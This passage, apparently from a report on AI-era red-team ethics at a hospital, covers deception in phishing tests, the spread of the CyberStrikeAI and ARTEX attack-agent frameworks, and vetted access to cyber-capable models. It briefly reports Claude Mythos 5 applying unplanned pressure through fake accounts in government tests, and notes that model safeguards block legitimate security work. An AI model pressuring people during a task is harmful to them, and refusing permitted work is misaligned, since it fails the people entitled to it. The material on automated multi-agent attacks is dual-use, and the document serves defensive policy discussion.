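|---|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading code | Movement under central control, up to a fixed number of machines | Barriers between parts of the network | How staff cope when infections double every few minutes |
| Locking the patient records | Encrypting invented files on a spare server, then restoring them from backup | Alerts for encryption, and the time to restore one server | Restoring every system while doctors work on paper |
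| Tampering with infusion pumps | An attack on an identical pump on a workbench | The pump's own protection | Whether nurses would notice a wrong dose |
| Threatening patients | A tester phones the press office, posing as a patient who has received a threat | Whether staff know whom to tell | Hundreds of calls in one morning |

The activity in the last row imitates a real crime. In 2020, an extortionist who had stolen records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, demanded money from individual patients.

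A stand-in for a real attack can make the defence look better or worse than it is. Encrypting thousands of files sets off many alerts, so a hospital that misses a small trial on a spare server might have noticed a real attack, though probably after losing some files. A hospital that restores one server in two hours may assume it could restore forty in a day, even though all forty depend on the same two engineers. The testers' report should list each behaviour they left out and the question this leaves open. The hospital can discuss some of those questions in a tabletop exercise.

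Financial regulators set similar limits before attackers had AI agents. The first edition of the European Central Bank's testing framework, from 2018, barred testers from destroying equipment, endangering critical services, and blackmailing, threatening or bribing employees.

AI providers also set limits. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which lets approved security professionals use Claude with fewer restrictions, prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and extortion at every level of access. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes block permitted work, so they may stop a stand-in that looks too much like the real attack.

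### How much deception a test needs

Attackers already use AI to deceive people, for example with fake login pages in a campaign against Japanese organisations. In 2025, *From Promise to Peril* described red teams also experimenting with language models to automate phishing, which uses deceptive messages to obtain passwords or plant malware. An exercise without deception would leave out a common part of real attacks.

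The people a red team deceives cannot consent beforehand without spoiling the test. Psychologists have long had the same problem. The American Psychological Association's ethics code governs research, not security tests, but its conditions for deception apply well here. Researchers may deceive participants only if the study's value justifies it and no honest method would work. They may not deceive participants if they expect the research to cause severe emotional distress, and they must explain the deception as early as they can.

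The condition about honest methods rules out more than it seems to. If the hospital wants to know whether its monitoring company would notice an intruder, testers can run an assumed-breach test without deceiving anyone. If it wants to know whether the IT helpdesk resets passwords over the phone, a tester can call and ask for a reset without cloning anyone's voice. A cloned voice only adds a test of whether staff accept a familiar voice as proof of identity. The hospital can often learn that by reading its helpdesk procedure. If staff aren't required to call the doctor back on a known number, the procedure needs changing whether or not anyone falls for the clone.

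When a test does need a clone of a doctor's voice, the team can ask the doctor for permission without alerting the secretary, who is the target. The team should tell the doctor what the clone will be used for, how long it will keep the recordings and whether an outside company will process them. The doctor may reasonably refuse, since the secretary might trust the doctor's calls less afterwards.

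Fake personas raise a different problem because the harm to employees grows the longer the deception lasts. Fabian expects attackers to use such personas to build trust slowly. If a secretary has exchanged messages with a friendly researcher for three months and confided in them about a divorce, she loses a friend as well as failing a test when the researcher turns out not to exist. The red team can instead have a volunteer play the secretary, or begin the exercise at the point where trust already exists. Neither option would measure how many employees would have befriended the persona, but the hospital can plan its defences assuming that someone would.

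### Personalised messages and distress

A language model can search an employee's public profiles and write a message tailored to that person, which might mention a conference or a parent's funeral. Real attackers would mention the funeral if it worked, but testers should use only information about people's work, and a member of the team should read each message before it goes out. An agent that runs the conversation itself may apply pressure that nobody planned, as Claude Mythos 5 did with its fake accounts in the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

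An impersonal message can also be cruel. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy emailed its staff a promise of a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people responded, then learned that they had failed a phishing test. The company apologised. Criminals do make the same promise, but the company could have learned how its staff handle suspicious links from a less hurtful message.

The result also depends largely on the choice of message. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital group, over eight months. Only 1.8 percent clicked the link in a message about updating an email password, but 30.8 percent clicked the link in one about a change to holiday policy. A red team that wants an alarming figure can get one by picking the right subject,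 and a model that tailors a message to each employee makes this even easier. The hospital should therefore be wary of comparing this year's click rate with last year's.

AI also makes it easy for a red team to deceive every employee at once, but this is seldom necessary. If ten of 200 randomly chosen employees click, the rate for the whole staff is probably between about 3 and 9 percent. Sending messages to another 2,000 people would narrow that range but would not change what the hospital should do, because even at 3 percent an attacker who writes to everyone will get a click.

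### Whether to name people in the results

By the end of the UC San Diego study, more than half of the employees had clicked on at least one of the messages. A list of those who clicked would mostly have shown who received the more tempting messages. Failure rates for trained and untrained staff differed by less than two percentage points. If the hospital disciplined everyone who clicked, it would punish much of its workforce for something its training had not prevented.

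Naming people can also discourage them from reporting a mistake. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. They found that employees' reports of suspicious messages were an effective way to detect new campaigns. The voluntary training page that employees saw after falling for a simulated attack did not make them more resilient, and may have made them more susceptible. The hospital would learn more from how quickly somebody reports the first message than from how many people click, and it needs people who have just clicked to be willing to report the message.

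Testers have to pass on some names. If they obtain a secretary's password, for example, the hospital has to know whose password to reset. The testers can give the name to whoever manages the accounts and leave it out of the report to managers. Under the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, people should not use personal information gathered for one purpose for a different purpose without consent. The purpose of a security test covers resetting the secretary's password but not reviewing the secretary's performance.

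Removing names is not always enough to keep people anonymous. "One of the two secretaries in cardiology" identifies a person to everyone in the department. The red team can report that the attack began with an office employee, unless the hospital needs to know the department to fix the problem.

### CyberStrikeAI

A red team that has built an attack agent has to decide whether to share it, and a decision to release it is hard to reverse, as CyberStrikeAI shows. This open-source penetration-testing platform combined planning, attack, human supervision and record-keeping in one program. Its documentation restricted testing to systems that users owned or had permission to attack, but nothing enforced the restriction. By spring 2026, attackers had used the platform against FortiGate appliances, which companies install to protect their networks.

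ThreatBook, a China-based security company, announced on 30 September that it had bought the platform. According to its *News Releases*, it also launched RedAgents, a commercial service for AI penetration testing, on 16 October.

That month, attackers used CyberStrikeAI against organisations in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that researchers at TrendAI, Trend Micro's business-security division, examined servers that three sets of attackers had left exposed. On one server, CyberStrikeAI had divided the work among 44 agents, which covered every stage from reconnaissance to data theft and produced forms and fake login pages in Japanese. In a short period, the platform checked at least 19 identifiable organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. It wrote a report on each in the same format,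 with an index of the evidence.

Those reports are what a penetration tester would give a client, and their lists of confirmed weaknesses were just as useful to the attackers. The reports establish only that the platform had tested the 19 organisations, not that it had breached them. TrendAI found no new kinds of weakness and described the work as "looking for unlocked doors", now thousands at a time.

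Evidence of successful attacks came in November. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky found attackers using the platform against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America. After breaking in, they used it to go from reconnaissance to control of a whole network. Italian and Swiss authorities also warned about attacks with such tools.

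On 26 November, eight weeks after the purchase, ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version from GitHub, citing its use by attackers. The company replaced it with a closed edition, which it offers through RedAgents to "verified enterprises only".

By then, users had made more than 1,300 forks, which are separate copies of the code that anyone can develop further. Some remained online after ThreatBook removed the original. The company advised people to question whether the copies were safe, which is sensible because one copy of ARTEX, the open-source attack framework, contained a backdoor. The advice also benefits ThreatBook, which sells the alternative, but a commercial motive would not make the reported attacks less real.

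### The case for publishing attack tools

Supporters of publication argue that defenders need these tools and that attackers will have them anyway.

There is good evidence that defenders benefit from powerful tools. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos models so that they could secure important software. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that they found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure is Anthropic's own, from a survey of some of its partners. Access to the programme was restricted, so the result is not evidence that such tools have to be public.

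One advantage of publishing code over restricting access is that outsiders can inspect it. ThreatBook made this argument for Flocks, its open-source platform for defenders, saying that buyers could audit "every line of agent behavior" before using it. A hospital that plans to run an attack agent on its live network has even more reason to want such an audit. A supplier could let customers read the code under a confidentiality agreement, but a hospital with three security staff probably wouldn't have time to do so and would benefit more if many outsiders had already inspected it.

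The second premise, that attackers will have the tools anyway, is true of some attackers. GTG-1002 built its own framework in 2025. Attackers can also adapt software made for other purposes. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Italy's cybersecurity agency found a campaign based on DeepSeek Harness, a system for running AI agents, with an added "Red Team Mode". It ran six agents, one of which coordinated the rest.

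Publishing these frameworks does make a real difference for less skilled criminals. Ian Gray of Flashpoint, a threat-intelligence company, told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors and offering to work for free to learn how to run the frameworks. Someone who needs a tutor to run a free tool probably couldn't have built it.

Once a tool is public, withdrawing it seems to achieve little. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 control panels that ARTEX users left visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. About 90 percent first appeared after ARTEX's author withdrew the code on 8 October. New panels rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day the original disappeared.

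The count overstates the number of attackers, because many of the panels belonged to researchers and red teams, and a panel that moved to a new address was counted twice. It also cannot show what would have happened without the withdrawal, because ARTEX became famous at about the same time. But it is strong evidence that the withdrawal did not stop the spread, so an author's best chance to limit misuse is before the first release.

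Selling a tool only to approved customers does not fully prevent misuse. Cobalt Strike, a commercial product that imitates intruders, dates from 2012. Martin (2026) notes in *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after ‘AI-driven’ security incident* that criminals and state-backed groups have widely used pirated versions.

### The case against publishing them

Opponents of publication argue that a free framework makes attacks cheaper, and that attackers adopt it faster than defenders can respond.

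The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found that these frameworks let attackers use the same techniques faster and against more organisations. Italy's cybersecurity agency went further and concluded that the frameworks give less experienced attackers a reach that used to require skill and resources.

But the framework is only part of what attackers need. Gray says that criminals are still working out how to run the tools and are looking for models without safeguards. They also have to pay for computing. In another of TrendAI's three cases, the attacker tried to break into AI services, apparently to get computing capacity cheaply. Gray expects the bigger change to come from criminals who rent out a complete service, including the framework, model and computing. Such a service could use a published framework or a private one.

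The claim about speed is well supported for adoption. On 20 November, users were copying the English version of ARTEX about once every two minutes. But defenders can study a published tool as quickly as attackers can adopt it. Every version of ARTEX has the same small icon on its control panel, which let the researchers count them. The security company ReversingLabs examined 184 versions that operators had built from 11 forks. The company described behaviour that defenders can look for whatever the tool is called, such as replacing a blocked address within minutes.

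These arguments support publishing some kinds of material and withholding others. Descriptions of how an agent behaves, how to detect it and how long the response took help defenders and add little to what attackers can do. CISA published a guide to defending against the frameworks without releasing a framework itself. A complete agent that links the stages of an attack would help a beginner more than anything else a red team could publish, while a recording is usually enough for a defender who only wants to test an alert. The hospital's testers could therefore publish how long each stage of the response took and which alerts worked, once the hospital has fixed its weaknesses. They should keep the working agent private and share it, if at all, only with red teams whose identity and purpose they can check. The decision is harder for a tool that performs one well-known step, because similar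 tools are already available.

### Vetted access to models

Model providers face the same choice with the models that run these frameworks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models "block most cyber work", because a skill that helps a tester find a flaw also helps a criminal exploit it. Approved security professionals can use the models with weaker blocks. In October 2026, Anthropic merged this programme and Project Glasswing into a single programme with three levels.

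| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, red teaming, threat emulation | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

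Applicants for Red Team Access must confirm that they run background checks and control their network connections, among other measures. An in-house team must also show that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can show that it holds a recognised accreditation or has been credited with a recently discovered vulnerability. A small firm with neither must have at least two certified testers, a year of business registration and evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

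The hospital would probably hire a testing firm, which would need a second approval because the basic approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. If Anthropic meets its target times, the two approvals take about three weeks. The programme also requires Anthropic to retain data, though some organisations can use an exemption for internal work. Data retention matters to a hospital whose patient records might reach Anthropic.

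OpenAI has a similar arrangement called Daybreak. *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Security Testing* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the company released the model in August under restricted access for vulnerability research and exploit testing. Its successor followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a few approved customers could use it at first, because of concern it could strengthen attacks. Google gave selected defenders early access to Gemini 4 Argon through its Fairwind Program, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (Park, 2026).

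### What vetting costs legitimate testers

The blocks also stop legitimate work. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), a security researcher's account from September, describes how Claude Opus 5.5 broke off an answer and an older model took over, although the researcher had planned nothing offensive. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger them. Van de Meer had run into the same block while tracing an ordinary software crash. To get access, van de Meer had to show photo identification, describe the work and provide public evidence of it.

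Van de Meer still supports the restriction, and would have been more worried if Anthropic had not had one. Others may find the terms harder to accept. Independent testers cannot get Red Team Access, because individuals can apply only for the defensive level, which does not cover penetration testing. Approved users still meet some blocks, although LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as an exchange in which specialists accept closer monitoring to get models without filters.

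Vetting makes it harder to pose as a security firm, as GTG-1002 did, because a claim alone no longer gets a user weaker safeguards. It doesn't restrict open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, so it only gives defenders a head start with each new model. That head start has recently lasted a few months. It is useful if defenders use the time to repair their systems, but a tester who waits six weeks for approval loses much of it.

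Approved access can also end without warning. In *The AI Shutdown No One Saw Coming*, Roche (2026) interviews the head of Copperhelm, a cloud-security company that belonged to Anthropic's programme and was building products on Mythos when the US government restricted access to the model in June. The company had to change its plans quickly, and its head now advises security teams to assume that any model can become unavailable. This is another reason for the hospital's exercise to use an open-weight model, as the extortion group does, since no provider can withdraw it halfway through the weekend.
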